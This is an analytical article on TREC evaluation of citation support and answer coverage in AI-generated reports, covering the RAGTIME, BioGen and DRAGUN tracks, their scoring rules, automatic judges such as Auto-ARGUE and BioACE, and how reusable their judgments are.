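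Pooling carried over well from search evaluation because the pooled items were documents, and most teams' search runs drew on much the same articles. In Lawrie and colleagues' table of 32 search runs, assessors had judged at least 94% of the top 20 documents for 22 runs, even though only the top three of each had automatically entered the pool. For the other ten, all from one team that searched only the English articles, assessors had judged between 22% and 42%. Those ten runs scored poorly, but some of their unjudged articles may have been relevant, which is the usual problem for systems outside the pool.

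In the second phase, assessors chose the questions that a good report should answer and turned the facts into nuggets. They finished 34 of the 61 requests, with an average of 16 nuggets each. In a trial run earlier in the year, language models had written an average of 146 nuggets from the highlighted passages. No report of 2,000 characters could cover that many, and a person would be unlikely to consider them all essential.

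In the third phase, assessors compared each sentence with each document it cited and rated the support as full, partial or none. They were supposed to judge every citation, while the RAG track's assessors judged only the first. This added little work because most teams attached about one citation to each sentence. A sentence counts as supported only if every document it cites fully supports it on its own.

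In the fourth phase, assessors compared 24,399 sentences with the nuggets and found that 9,485 of them, or 39%, mentioned at least one. A mention counts only if the sentence also passed the support test.

RAGTIME requires the same sentence to provide both the content and the evidence. Without that condition, a system could get high scores for content and support without giving the reader a fact that can be checked. A language model trained on text about famous films could write, without using a source, that *Endgame* took the record in 2019, and then cite any article. It could raise its support score by adding sentences copied from articles about something else.

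### One answer under three rules

Evaluators have now used three different rules for a sentence with several citations. Suppose an answer has four sentences, each with a claim that needs a source:

1. The first sentence has one citation, which fully supports it.
2. The second has two citations, each of which supports a different half of it.
3. The third has a citation that fully supports it, followed by an irrelevant one.
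4. The fourth has no citation.

The 2023 audit measures whether a sentence's citations together support it. The RAG track checks only the first citation, while RAGTIME requires every citation to support the sentence on its own.

| Sentence | Together (2023 audit) | First citation (RAG track) | Each alone (RAGTIME) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one good citation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: two halves | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
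| 3: one good, one irrelevant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4: no citation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Share supported** | **0.75** | **0.625** | **0.25** |

The same answer is therefore 75% or 25% supported, even with no disagreement about what the sources contain. The scores also depend on which sentences are counted in the denominator. If the fourth sentence were only an introduction, the 2023 audit would leave it out and the score would rise to 1.00. ARGUE would also leave it out, giving 1/3, or 0.33. The RAG track counts every sentence, so its score would stay at 0.625. Lawrie and colleagues define RAGTIME's score as a share of the report's sentences, so it would stay at 0.25.

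*Insider Knowledge* (2026), a study of how much systems gain when their developers know the nuggets in advance, uses a different measure: the share of individual citations that support their sentence. In this answer, two of the five citations do, so the score is 0.4.

Lawrie and colleagues chose the strict rule because a grade of partial support doesn't record which part of the sentence the document supports. The rule also suits a multilingual track, because if a sentence cites a Chinese article for one half and an Arabic one for the other, few assessors could read both. But it penalises systems for combining information from several languages, which is their task in RAGTIME. NIST's *2025 RAGTIME Track* (2025) provides the citation judgments for each run, so researchers can apply other rules to them. They still couldn't work out the joint score, because two partially supporting documents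 may support different halves of a sentence or the same half.

The rule also penalizes extra citations. The three runs from Central South University averaged 3.4 citations per sentence and had the lowest support scores in the multilingual task (0.13, 0.10 and 0.04). If each citation had a 55% chance of supporting its sentence, independently of the others, the chance that all of a sentence's citations supported it would be about $0.55^{3.4} = 0.13$. A team that attached one citation of the same quality to each sentence would score 0.55. The best of the three runs may have cited about as accurately as many runs that scored four times as high. In RAGTIME, a system can also lose credit for the nugget in a sentence by adding an unnecessary citation.

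### The missing third

RAGTIME needed 25,032 judgments of whether a document supported a sentence. Assessors made only 17,071, because something went wrong when the organisers handed out the work. OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini supplied the remaining 7,961, or 32%. Lawrie and colleagues at one point call unjudged citations "rare", which is hard to reconcile with that number. NIST's *Runs* page, which lists the submissions, labels the resulting score files "almost-human".

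The organisers tested GPT-5 Mini on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that assessors had already judged. The assessors agreed with 81.5% of the model's findings of support (its precision), and the model recognised 81.4% of the pairs they considered supported (its recall). If half of the sample was supported, the model and the assessors agreed on about 81% of the pairs, for a kappa of about 0.63. GPT-4o and the RAG track's assessors reached 0.47 when partial and no support counted as one grade. Lawrie and colleagues report that the organisers' agreement with the assessors was similar when they checked a small sample by hand.

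To find out how much the model's judgments mattered, the organisers calculated two more versions of every score. The pessimistic version treats every missing judgment as "not supported" and the optimistic version treats every one as "supported", so the score that assessors would have produced lies between them. The table shows Kendall's tau between the ranking with GPT-5 Mini's judgments and the ranking from each version.

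| Measure | Tau with optimistic version | Tau with pessimistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence support | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| Nugget coverage | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| F1 (combined score) | 0.77 | 0.999 |

A tau of 0.48 means that about 26% of the pairs of runs change places. Some runs must therefore have lost a far larger share of their judgments than others. If the shares had been equal, the optimistic version would have raised all the scores by roughly the same amount, and this couldn't have happened. Suppose assessors found support for 50% of run A's sentences and never saw another 10%, while for run B the figures are 40% and 35%. A leads by 0.50 to 0.40 in the pessimistic version, but B leads by 0.75 to 0.60 in the optimistic one. The organisers sorted the pairs to be judged by document and language before assigning them, so a run that relied on one language could easily have lost more than the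 rest.

The official ranking is close to the pessimistic one, and Lawrie and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 Mini was very strict. But a strict judge should have missed many supported pairs in the check sample and rarely found support where there was none. The model's precision and recall were nearly equal there, so it found support about as often as the assessors did. For nugget coverage, the correlation between the filled and pessimistic scores on single topics was 1.0000, so the model must have rejected almost every missing citation that could have earned a nugget. Perhaps the missing pairs were unusually bad, or the model received the wrong text or none. Either way, the test on 1,000 pairs doesn't reliably show how the model behaved on the other 7,961.

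One run makes the second explanation more plausible. Dietz and colleagues report that an automatic judge gave their run ansR-most-common a support score of 0.973. In the official table, its score from the assessors and GPT-5 Mini is 0.206, far below the team's other runs, which used much the same method. Missing judgments would explain the low score better than poor quality would.

In ordinary pooling, evaluators can usually count unjudged documents as not relevant, because the systems ranked them low. An unjudged citation, however, is one that the system chose as evidence and the assessors missed by accident, so it is roughly as likely to support its sentence as a judged one. Counting unjudged citations as failures lowers the scores of runs that happened to have more of them.

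### Assessors against Auto-ARGUE

*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) turned the framework into a program. A language model answers yes or no to questions such as whether a document supports a sentence, and the program looks up the rest in the assessors' data. It checks support one citation at a time, as *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) points out, so it follows the same strict rule as RAGTIME's assessors. It still needs nuggets written by people, so *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes the results as only partly automatic.

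The organisers ran Auto-ARGUE on the short reports that the assessors had judged, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the judge. The table shows seven of the runs. "Assessors" includes the judgments that GPT-5 Mini supplied.

| Run | Support, Auto-ARGUE | Support, assessors | Nugget coverage, Auto-ARGUE | Nugget coverage, assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cru-ablR | 0.961 | 0.559 | 0.362 | 0.174 |
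| cru-ablR-PlaidX | 0.934 | 0.643 | 0.347 | 0.178 |
| extractive_rag | 0.771 | 0.550 | 0.498 | 0.227 |
| las_ag_round_robin | 0.732 | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.232 |
| hltime-gpt5.searcher | 0.660 | 0.338 | 0.500 | 0.176 |
| v1_qwen | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.223 | 0.005 |
| duth-mlir-pybm25-report | 0.971 | 0.475 | 0.009 | 0.000 |

For the multilingual runs, the median support score is 0.77 according to Auto-ARGUE and 0.43 according to the assessors. Across all the runs, the tau between Auto-ARGUE's ranking and the assessors' is 0.663 for support, 0.549 for nugget coverage and 0.622 for the combined score. Lawrie and colleagues describe this as a strong correlation, but at a tau of 0.663, about 17% of the pairs of runs are in opposite order in the two rankings. In the RAG track, the comparable tau values for support were mostly between 0.84 and 0.89.

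The organisers also tried a version of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking and less to swaps between runs with nearly equal scores. For support, this version was lower than ordinary tau, at 0.521. It should have been higher if the two methods had disagreed mainly about runs with nearly equal scores.

Some of the disagreement comes from the missing judgments. Suppose cru-ablR lost the average 32% of its judgments and GPT-5 Mini rejected all of these citations. The run has almost exactly one citation per sentence, so the assessors would have found support for 82% of the sentences they judged (0.559 / 0.682). This is still below 0.961, but the gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to 14. This is a rough estimate because nobody has published the share of missing judgments for each run.

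Auto-ARGUE also overstates support for this run. Dietz and colleagues built the system to test each sentence before including it in the report, using the same prompt that Auto-ARGUE uses for scoring. They say that high support scores are "by design". Two of their similar runs give a rough measure of the effect, because ansR-conf used this test and ansR-bareconf skipped it. The test raised Auto-ARGUE's support score by 12 points (from 0.827 to 0.946) and the assessors' score by 5 points (from 0.487 to 0.541). ALCE's automatic recall also exaggerated the gain when a system used it to pick its answers.

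Auto-ARGUE and the assessors seem to measure nugget coverage differently. Auto-ARGUE found support for only 0.4% of the sentences in v1_qwen but gave the run 0.223 for coverage, while the assessors gave it 0.005. Auto-ARGUE may ignore support when it counts nuggets, or it may accept one good citation where the assessors' rule requires every citation to be good. Either would help explain why its coverage scores are about twice the assessors' for most runs.

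### Is citation accuracy nearly solved?

The assessors' scores reported by Lawrie and colleagues don't support their conclusion that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem, provided that systems include reasonable checks. The highest support score of any run is 0.643, and more than half of the multilingual runs are below 0.45. Only the automatic scores suggest that the problem is nearly solved, and the highest of these among the multilingual runs went to systems that had used the scoring prompt to filter their sentences.

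The table can't refute the remark either. With the same correction as before, the support rate would be about 94% for the best run and 63% for the median run. Checks seem to help, since assessors gave seven of the eight highest support scores to runs in which Dietz's team had filtered the sentences. So a careful system can plausibly cite accurately, at least when each sentence reports one fact from one article, but the typical system in the track fell well short of that even on the generous estimate.

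The strict rule makes the problem look harder than joint support would, which is another reason not to compare 0.643 with figures from elsewhere. But it can't explain the low scores of the many runs with one citation per sentence, because all three rules score a sentence with a single good citation the same way.

### Support without content

The run duth-mlir-pybm25-report had the highest automatic support score in the campaign, 0.971, but covered almost no nuggets. NIST lists it as a baseline that uses BM25, a standard keyword search. According to the descriptions of the same team's other runs, the system took the top 20 documents, copied up to six sentences that shared many words with the request, and cited the article each sentence came from.

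Like ALCE's copying baseline, such a system scores well on support even if the articles have little to do with the request. Auto-ARGUE found 0.9% of the nuggets in this run, and the assessors found none. The team's reports averaged about 1,000 characters, half of what the rules allowed, so the system had room for more material.

RAGTIME's combined score deals with this by taking the harmonic mean of support *P* and nugget coverage *R*:

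$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values. With 0.971 and 0.009, it is 0.018, while the ordinary average is 0.49. The track calculates F1 for each topic and then averages, which gives 0.017. The published F1 scores based on the assessors' judgments appear to contain an error. For extractive_rag, 0.550 and 0.227 give 0.32, but the table has 0.145, and the other runs' scores are too low by a similar factor. Averaging over topics lowers the automatic scores for the top runs by less than 10%, so it can't explain the gap. The calculation most likely left out the 2 in the F1 formula, which wouldn't affect the ranking.

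Covering the nuggets was hard for every system. The highest coverage the assessors found for any run was 0.232, and that run had a support score of only 0.312. The scoring partly explains the low coverage, since each missing or superfluous citation can remove a nugget. But even according to Auto-ARGUE, no run covered more than half of the nuggets on average in its short reports.

### Longer reports and the 2026 track

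Every request also came in a long version, which allowed reports of up to 10,000 characters instead of 2,000. Having assessors judge those reports would have been too expensive, so the organisers scored them with Auto-ARGUE and the existing nuggets. Nuggets can be reused because they list what a report should contain and don't depend on any one report's wording. No such list exists for support, so Auto-ARGUE had to judge every citation in the long reports from scratch.

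The highest nugget coverage rose from 0.50 to 0.64, as expected with longer reports. The evidence is weak for Lawrie and colleagues' conclusion that systems invent more as reports get longer. Of the 46 multilingual runs with both scores, 25 fell in support, 19 rose and two stayed the same.

The system rankings for short and long reports have a tau of 0.849 for support but only 0.600 for the combined score. The organisers suspect noise in Auto-ARGUE, but at least some of the change in ranking is real, because not every system made use of the higher length limit. The organisers' own run, extractive_rag, produced reports of the same average length under both limits. Its combined score was 0.562 for both, which ranked second among the short reports and 29th among the long ones.

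RAGTIME continued in 2026. NIST lists the languages as English, Russian, Chinese and Spanish, which replaces Arabic, and asked for runs by mid-to-late July. According to Lawrie and colleagues, the organisers planned to drop the English-only task and add one on writing nuggets. For each request, a system proposes questions that a good report should answer, and assessors compare these with their own nuggets. The results will matter for how much human work future collections need, because writing nuggets is the main part of the evaluation that Auto-ARGUE still leaves to people. No scores from the 2026 track seem to be public yet.

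## BioGen: finding the medical papers that support or contradict a given sentence

RAGTIME's organisers could pool documents but not support judgments, because every system wrote its own sentences. Another TREC track, Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen), avoided this problem in 2025 by giving every team the same answer sentences and asking for medical papers that support or contradict each one. It also kept the more familiar task it had started with in 2024, in which systems write their own answers and cite sources for them.

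### Questions from the public, judgments from clinicians

*Overview of TREC 2024 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2024) describes the track's first year. Of the 65 questions, 40 came from members of the public who had written to the US National Library of Medicine. One person asked why covid patients have low iron but high ferritin. Systems searched 20.7 million abstracts from PubMed, the library's index of biomedical papers, and could cite up to three for each sentence of an answer. Five teams submitted 30 runs. The 2025 track had 30 new questions of this kind and 26.8 million abstracts.

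Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *A Dataset of Medical Questions Paired with Automatically Generated Answers*, published the judgments for the 40 questions from the public. Clinicians working for the company Centaur Labs made them, with at least three people voting on each item. They labelled every answer sentence as required, borderline, unnecessary or inappropriate (meaning that it could harm the patient), and gave every citation one of four labels:

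- **Supports:** at least one sentence in the abstract agrees with the answer sentence, and none contradicts it.
- **Contradicts:** at least one sentence in the abstract disagrees with the answer sentence or states the opposite.
- **Neutral:** the abstract is on the topic but neither confirms nor refutes the answer sentence.
- **Not relevant:** the abstract has nothing to do with the answer sentence.

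Of 8,111 citations, 5,489 (68%) supported their sentence. The clinicians judged only titles and abstracts, so a citation does not count as support if the paper supports the sentence only in its full text.

The "neutral" label distinguishes support from relevance, which the RAG track's wording did not. The two can differ widely, as in a 2025 run from the team uniud, where 74% of the cited papers were relevant but only 29% of the citations supported their sentence.

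Gupta and colleagues report the average share of annotators who chose the winning label, which was 82% for "supports", 68% for "contradicts" and 60% for "neutral". But that share is already 67% when only two out of three annotators agree. If every citation had exactly three annotators and at least two always agreed, two annotators picked at random would agree on about 64% of the citations labelled "supports" and only 35% of those labelled "contradicts". These assumptions can't hold exactly, because they rule out the 60% reported for "neutral", so the real numbers will differ somewhat. Still, it looks as if at least one clinician chose a different label for most citations labelled "contradicts".

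### Scores for answers that systems wrote

BioGen's main citation measures are *coverage*, the share of answer sentences with at least one supporting citation, and the *support rate*, the share of citations that support their sentence. Coverage adds a fourth rule to the three in the RAGTIME section. In that section's four-sentence example, coverage counts the sentence with one good citation and the sentence with one good and one irrelevant citation, but not the uncited sentence. It is unclear whether the sentence with two half-supporting citations counts, because BioGen's labels have no grade for partial support, so coverage is either 0.50 or 0.75.

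A system can raise its coverage by citing more papers in case one of them fits, but a low support rate shows when this has happened. In 2024, one run built on a small Llama model had 88% coverage but a 55% support rate, while one built on GPT-4o had 83% coverage and an 80% support rate.

The organisers also pooled the required sentences from all runs, and a program sorted them into ten clusters per question. An answer's completeness is the share of those clusters that contain at least one of its sentences. The best 2024 run scored 46%, or 43% if only supported sentences counted. The program always makes ten clusters, even if a question has only four points worth making, so a short answer that makes each point once can't score 100%.

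*Overview of TREC 2025 Biomedical Generative Retrieval (BioGen) Track* (Gupta, Demner-Fushman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers selected 30 runs for expert evaluation, but only 17 received a complete set of judgments. The organisers published scores only for those 17, which avoids RAGTIME's problem of filling gaps with a model's estimates but leaves the other 13 without expert scores. Among the 17, coverage ranged from 31% to 88% and the support rate from 23% to 92%.

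### A fixed sentence can have a pool

The new task in 2025 started from 194 sentences that experts had written as answers to the 40 questions from the public. One sentence says that stress management, or an hour with dogs, can lower cortisol levels, and it came with two papers already known to support it. According to TREC's guidelines, a system could add supporting and contradicting papers, up to three of each. It had to list the contradicting papers first because the organisers considered them more important.

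Every system is given the same sentence, so a judgment about whether a paper supports or contradicts it applies to any system that returns that paper. In an invented example, three systems each return three papers as support for the cortisol sentence. The nine results contain six different papers. An assessor reads all six and finds that p1, p2, p3 and p4 support the sentence.

| System | Papers returned | Precision | Recall | Soft recall |
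|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | p1, p2, p3 | 3/3 | 3/4 | 1 |
| B | p2, p4, p5 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 1 |
| C | p1, p5, p6 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |

This is ordinary pooling, except that the sentence replaces the topic and support replaces relevance. If a new system returns p2, p4 and p7 next year, only p7 is unjudged. Recall also has its old meaning again, because every system is scored against the same list of known supporting papers.

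As with any pool, that list will be incomplete. The limit of three papers also restricts recall. If 30 known papers support a sentence, no system can have a recall above 10%, so recall is informative only for sentences with few supporting papers, unless the organisers raise the limit.

### The pool the organisers built

In practice the organisers did not estimate recall. Gupta and colleagues pooled one run from each of the seven teams plus their own baseline, for only ten of the 40 questions. They favoured papers that several runs had returned, but made sure every run and every sentence was represented. Experts then judged 244 abstracts, this time with an extra label for partial support. The overview gives no agreement figures for these judgements.

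Ten questions have about 49 sentences on average, so this is about five abstracts per sentence. The eight runs could have returned up to 48 abstracts per sentence. Judging all of these for all 194 sentences would have taken at most 9,312 judgments, and fewer after removing duplicates. The RAG track's assessors made more judgments than that in 2024.

Because many of the returned papers had no judgment, the organisers used "soft recall", which is 1 if a system returned at least one paper that the experts had accepted for the sentence, and 0 otherwise. This measure ignores how many accepted papers a system found, so A and C in the table both score 1, although A found three times as many supporting papers. The overview defines precision over judged papers only. The selection of papers for judging may also favour systems that behave like the others, because a paper that only one system found was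 less likely to be judged. Among contradicting papers, which are hard to find, those found by only one system may be the most valuable.

When partial support counted as correct, two runs reached the highest precision for supporting papers, 68%, compared with 55% for the baseline. For contradicting papers, the baseline had the highest scores, with 8% precision and 10% soft recall. Gupta and colleagues conclude that systems struggle to find contradicting evidence.

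Systems probably do struggle to find contradicting papers, but we can't tell from these scores how badly. Soft recall gives a sentence 0 if the experts found no contradicting paper for it, even if no such paper exists. Some of the sentences are close to definitions, such as one saying that cannabidiol is a chemical found in cannabis, and all of them came from experts who had already found support for them in the literature. If only a fifth of the sentences had a contradicting paper in the pool, a perfect system would get a soft recall of about 20%, and the baseline's 10% would look respectable. The overview doesn't give the number of contradicting papers in the pool, so we don't know the highest possible score.

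### What a check of citations misses

The organisers' sample answer for 2025 is about how enlarged tonsils relate to malocclusion (misaligned teeth). It gives two citations for the statement that most studies find a link, then cites another study that concluded tonsil size is not a risk factor.

Suppose a system leaves out the last sentence and writes only that enlarged tonsils make malocclusion more likely, citing the first two papers. Because both papers support this claim, the answer would get full marks in the 2023 audit, the RAG track and RAGTIME, and in BioGen's own measures of coverage and support. An assessor who opens every citation won't see the third paper, because the system didn't cite it. Finding it requires a search of the rest of the literature, which is why the 2025 task asks for one.

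For answers that systems write, BioGen's *contradict rate* is the share of a system's own citations that contradict the sentence they are attached to, so it doesn't measure whether the system finds papers that disagree. The rate ranged from 1% to 7% across the 17 runs. A low rate is good, but a system can reach zero by ignoring every paper that disagrees with it. In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues at GE HealthCare (2026) count a rate of zero among the successes of a system meant to be an "honest evidence synthesizer", but that rate isn't evidence that the system is honest. An honest answer would report the disagreement in a separate sentence, as the organisers' sample does, and the dissenting paper would then *support* that sentence.

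Sahoo and colleagues explain that contradicting papers are hard to find because search models that compare texts by meaning tend to treat texts on the same subject as agreeing. If one study reports that a biomarker is correlated with a disease and another finds no association after adjusting for other factors, such a model will often rank the first highly and miss the second. The team therefore used a keyword search to collect 1,000 abstracts, kept sentences with negations such as "no evidence of", and had a small language model classify them. This method will miss many contradictions that contain no negation, such as a study in which cortisol rose when the given sentence says it falls.

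On SciFact, a much smaller dataset with known supporting and contradicting abstracts, their method scored 0.75 for contradictions. At TREC, its F1 for contradictions was 0.09 according to the automatic judge, the second-best result of any team. The measures differ, so the size of the drop means little, but good results on claims with known counter-evidence evidently don't carry over to searching millions of abstracts for evidence against sentences that may have none.

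A contradicting paper also doesn't show that the sentence is false. BioGen's labels don't record whether the paper reports a large trial or a small survey, or whether it studied the same kind of patient as the sentence describes, so someone still has to weigh the evidence.

### BioACE against the experts

The organisers scored all runs with their own program, which *BioACE* (Gupta, Bartels and Demner-Fushman, 2026) describes. For answers that systems wrote, Meta's Llama 3.3 labelled each pair of a sentence and a cited abstract "supports", "contradicts" or "neutral". The table shows six of the 17 runs that also have complete expert judgments. All scores are percentages.

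| Run | Coverage, experts | Coverage, BioACE | Support rate, experts | Support rate, BioACE | Contradict rate, experts | Contradict rate, BioACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam, Llama 70B | 87.6 | 98.8 | 79.0 | 98.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| dal, DeepSeek-R1 | 85.2 | 95.6 | 85.5 | 96.7 | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| hltbio-lg.searcher | 66.3 | 93.5 | 63.8 | 94.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GE HealthCare | 50.1 | 73.6 | 51.7 | 94.4 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
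| Baseline | 38.4 | 55.8 | 45.0 | 77.8 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| uniud, run 1 | 32.9 | 75.6 | 29.4 | 77.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

BioACE gave all 17 runs higher coverage and a higher support rate than the experts did. The median support rate was 94% according to BioACE and 69% according to the experts. Gupta and colleagues write that the automatic and expert scores for citations aligned, but leave calculating a correlation to later work. Calculated from the published scores, Kendall's tau is 0.68 for coverage, 0.75 for the support rate and 0.04 for the contradict rate. So BioACE separates good runs from bad ones fairly well, though the tau for the support rate drops to 0.59 without the four weakest runs. Its ranking by contradict rate is practically unrelated to the experts' ranking.

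Gupta and colleagues are less optimistic in the program's own paper. On the 2024 judgments, they found a tau of 0.85 to 0.88 for coverage, depending on how much of the text the model saw and in what form, but only 0.28 to 0.39 for the support rate and 0.21 to 0.31 for the contradict rate. They call the agreement on citations low. Coverage is easier because each sentence needs only one good citation, so a model can misjudge the others without changing the score.

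For single citations, Llama 3.3 had an F1 of about 76% to 79%. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because 68% of the citations were supporting, so a program that always answered "supports" would have an F1 of 81% for that label. The paper doesn't say whether it calculated F1 for that label alone or averaged it over all the labels. If it averaged, 81% would not be a fair comparison.

In the task with fixed sentences, BioACE's scores for contradictions also differ from the experts'. BioACE scored GE HealthCare's run above the baseline, with an F1 of 8.6% against 4.7%, while the experts scored no run above the baseline. With ten questions and so few contradictions, one or two papers could account for the difference.

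### Finding evidence and citing it

The task gives the system a fixed sentence, so it tests whether the system can find evidence for someone else's text. A system that does this well may still attach poor citations to its own text. GE HealthCare's run shared first place for the precision of its supporting papers in the fixed-sentence task, but when the team's system had to write the answers, it came 13th of 17 for both coverage and support rate. This comparison is weak evidence, because it covers only one team and its two systems differed in more than the task, but the two rankings are not guaranteed to agree.

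The fixed sentences are also easier to handle than generated text in one respect, because each came with at least one supporting paper. A system therefore never has to detect unsupported sentences, which is the main purpose of auditing AI answers.

The judgments can be reused only for these 194 sentences, and only if they are published. NIST's *2025 BioGen Track* (2026) offers the questions and sentences for download and points to BioACE for scoring, but doesn't list the experts' labels for the 244 abstracts.

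## DRAGUN 2025: reusing judgments on answers that no one has judged

BioGen's sentences are fixed, so a judgment about whether a source supports one of them can be reused. This doesn't work when systems write their own answers, because each new system will mostly write sentences that no one has judged, however many assessors have already read. Gienapp, Scells and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval*. A search engine ranks a finite set of documents, so assessors could in principle judge everything it might return, but a language model chooses from the infinite set of all possible texts.

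Gienapp and colleagues argue that the usual rule of counting unjudged items as not relevant wouldn't give useful results for generated answers, and that evaluators need ways to transfer old judgments to new text. When assessors later read unjudged documents for TREC-8, they found 4% relevant, but 42% of the judged citations in the TREC 2024 RAG track fully supported their sentence. If a new system's citations are about as good as the ones in that track, counting its unjudged citations as failures would be wrong about ten times as often as counting unjudged documents as not relevant.

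### A judged document and a new sentence

Suppose document d2 in the heat pump example contains this passage: "At −15 °C, the heat pumps delivered twice as much heat as the electricity they used. Below −25 °C, most of them switched to an electric heating element." An assessor has marked d2 as relevant and judged two sentences that cite it. System A wrote that at −15 °C, heat pumps deliver twice as much heat as they use in electricity, which d2 supports. System B wrote that most heat pumps break down below −25 °C, which d2 does not support.

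A year later, System D cites d2 for three new sentences. One way to reuse the old judgments is to give each new sentence the label of the most similar judged sentence.

| System D's sentence | Most similar judged sentence | Label copied from it | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| At −15 °C, a heat pump gives out double the energy it draws from the grid | System A's | supported | supported |
| Heat pumps deliver twice as much heat as they use in electricity at −25 °C | System A's | supported | not supported |
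| Most heat pumps fall back on electric heating below −25 °C | System B's | not supported | supported |

Counting unjudged pairs as failures gives System D a support rate of 0, when the correct rate is 2/3. Copying labels also gives 2/3, but only because two wrong labels cancel out. System D's second sentence differs from System A's by a single digit, and whether d2 supports it depends on that digit.

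Some of the old work does carry over, depending on what each judgment was about.

| Judgment | What it is about | Can it serve a new answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | topic and document | yes, if the new system cites a judged document |
| Nugget or expected answer | topic | yes, but someone has to check whether the new answer contains it |
| Confirmation of a nugget by a document | nugget and document | yes, for a sentence that states only that fact |
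| Support | sentence and document | only if the new system writes the same sentence |

The third row describes the nuggets in ARGUE, the framework behind RAGTIME. The nuggets pair each acceptable answer with the documents that confirm it. This comes closest to a reusable support judgment because it concerns a fact rather than a particular wording. If the assessors had recorded that d2 confirms "twice as much heat at −15 °C", that record would be enough to judge System D's first sentence. But assessors would still have to judge any sentence that adds something to the fact, or that is about a fact nobody listed. In RAGTIME, only 39% of the sentences mentioned a nugget.

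### Missing judgments in conversational search

Conversational search is an intermediate case. Systems still return documents from a fixed collection, but each question can depend on earlier ones, so systems can interpret the same question differently and retrieve different documents. *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (Abbasiantaeb, Meng and colleagues, 2025) measured how many judgments a new system would lack in two TREC conversational collections, CAsT 22 and iKAT 23, using the leave-one-out test with one whole team left out at a time.

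A removed team had, on average, about 7.6 unjudged documents in CAsT 22 and about 18.6 in iKAT 23. Fewer systems contributed to the pool for iKAT 23, its conversations are tailored to a particular user, and it included systems built on language models, which may have retrieved a wider range of documents. Abbasiantaeb and colleagues could not say which of these differences mattered most.

As the conversations went on, the number of missing judgments rose, but the number of missing relevant documents fell. The systems' results differed more in later turns mainly because they retrieved different irrelevant documents, and the ranking from the reduced judgments agreed better with the original ranking there than in early turns. A missing judgment harms a new system only if it would have been favourable. This makes missing judgments somewhat less of a problem for document retrieval, but hardly less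 of one for citations, because so many citations would pass.

### Expected answers for 30 news articles

DRAGUN ("Detection, Retrieval, and Augmented Generation for Understanding News") was a TREC track meant to help readers decide how much to trust a news article. It began in 2024 as the Lateral Reading track, and 2025 was its second and last year (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, *Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track*). The older name refers to professional fact-checkers' habit of leaving a page early to find out what others say about its publisher and its claims.

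The organisers chose 30 articles published by 28 outlets from 2019 to 2021. In the first task, systems had to propose ten questions that a careful reader should investigate about each article, ranked by importance. In the second and main task, they wrote a background report of up to 250 words on each article. They searched the same 114 million passages as the RAG track's systems and could cite up to three passages per sentence.

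Assessors prepared the evaluation before they saw any system's output. Three of them researched each article independently, using any search tools they liked, sometimes for several hours. Each wrote down questions that a good report should answer, with short expected answers and at least one web page supporting each answer. One of the three then merged the lists into a rubric of at most ten questions and labelled each question "have to know" (4 points), "good to know" (2) or "nice to know" (1). The guidelines suggested the highest label for a question that all three assessors had thought of. The 30 rubrics have 236 questions and 551 expected answers.

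One "have to know" question for an article in *The Verge* about Epic Games suing Apple is what *The Verge* is. The three expected answers are that it is a technology news site in New York owned by Vox Media, that it leans slightly left and has high credibility, and that it has failed no fact checks in the last five years. The third answer will go out of date, so even expected answers can't be reused forever.

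### How the reports were scored

An assessor read each report and compared it with every expected answer. The label was "supports" if the report gave the main points of the answer, "partial" if it gave some of them, "contradicts" if it conflicted with the answer, and "none" if it didn't address it. Let $w_q$ be the weight of question $q$, $A_q$ its set of expected answers, and $v(a)$ the value of the label for answer $a$: 1 for "supports", 0.5 for "partial" and 0 otherwise. The report's score for the article is

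$$S = \frac{1}{\sum_q w_q}\sum_q \frac{w_q}{|A_q|}\sum_{a \in A_q} v(a)$$

The assessors' guidelines include a one-sentence report on an opinion piece by Steve Milloy about Canadian wildfires. The sentence mentions that Milloy rejects the scientific consensus on climate change, which is one of three expected answers to a question worth 4 points. The sample rubric has five questions worth 4 points, three worth 2 and two worth 1, for a total of 28. The report therefore scores (4/3)/28, or about 0.05.

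The best of the 28 submitted runs, one of the organisers' own baselines, averaged 0.23. No run could have come close to 1, because 250-word reports have little room for some 18 expected answers and because the assessors had searched the whole web while the systems were restricted to an older collection. The organisers accepted this limit because nuggets taken from the systems' own output would leave out whatever every system had missed.

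Contradictions made up only 0.8% of the labels, from which the organisers conclude that factual errors are not the main problem. However, 86.4% of the labels were "none", meaning that the report didn't address the expected answer. When a report did address one, it contradicted it about 6% of the time, which is less reassuring. The labels also didn't count false statements on matters outside the rubric.

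For the first task, assessors compared the systems' questions with the questions in the rubrics. There was only enough money to judge 12,733 of the 87,320 possible pairs. For each rubric question, two small language models each picked the most similar of a system's ten questions, and the assessor judged the one or two questions picked. Pairs that were not judged got no credit. The published counts imply that the two models picked the same question only about 54% of the time, so a third model might well have picked other questions that deserved credit.

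### An automatic judge for later systems

Only the rubrics can be reused. Each of the assessors' 15,428 labels applies to one particular report, so the labels are no more reusable than support judgments. A new run needs 551 new decisions about whether its reports contain the expected answers, and TREC assessors are unlikely to make them because the track has ended.

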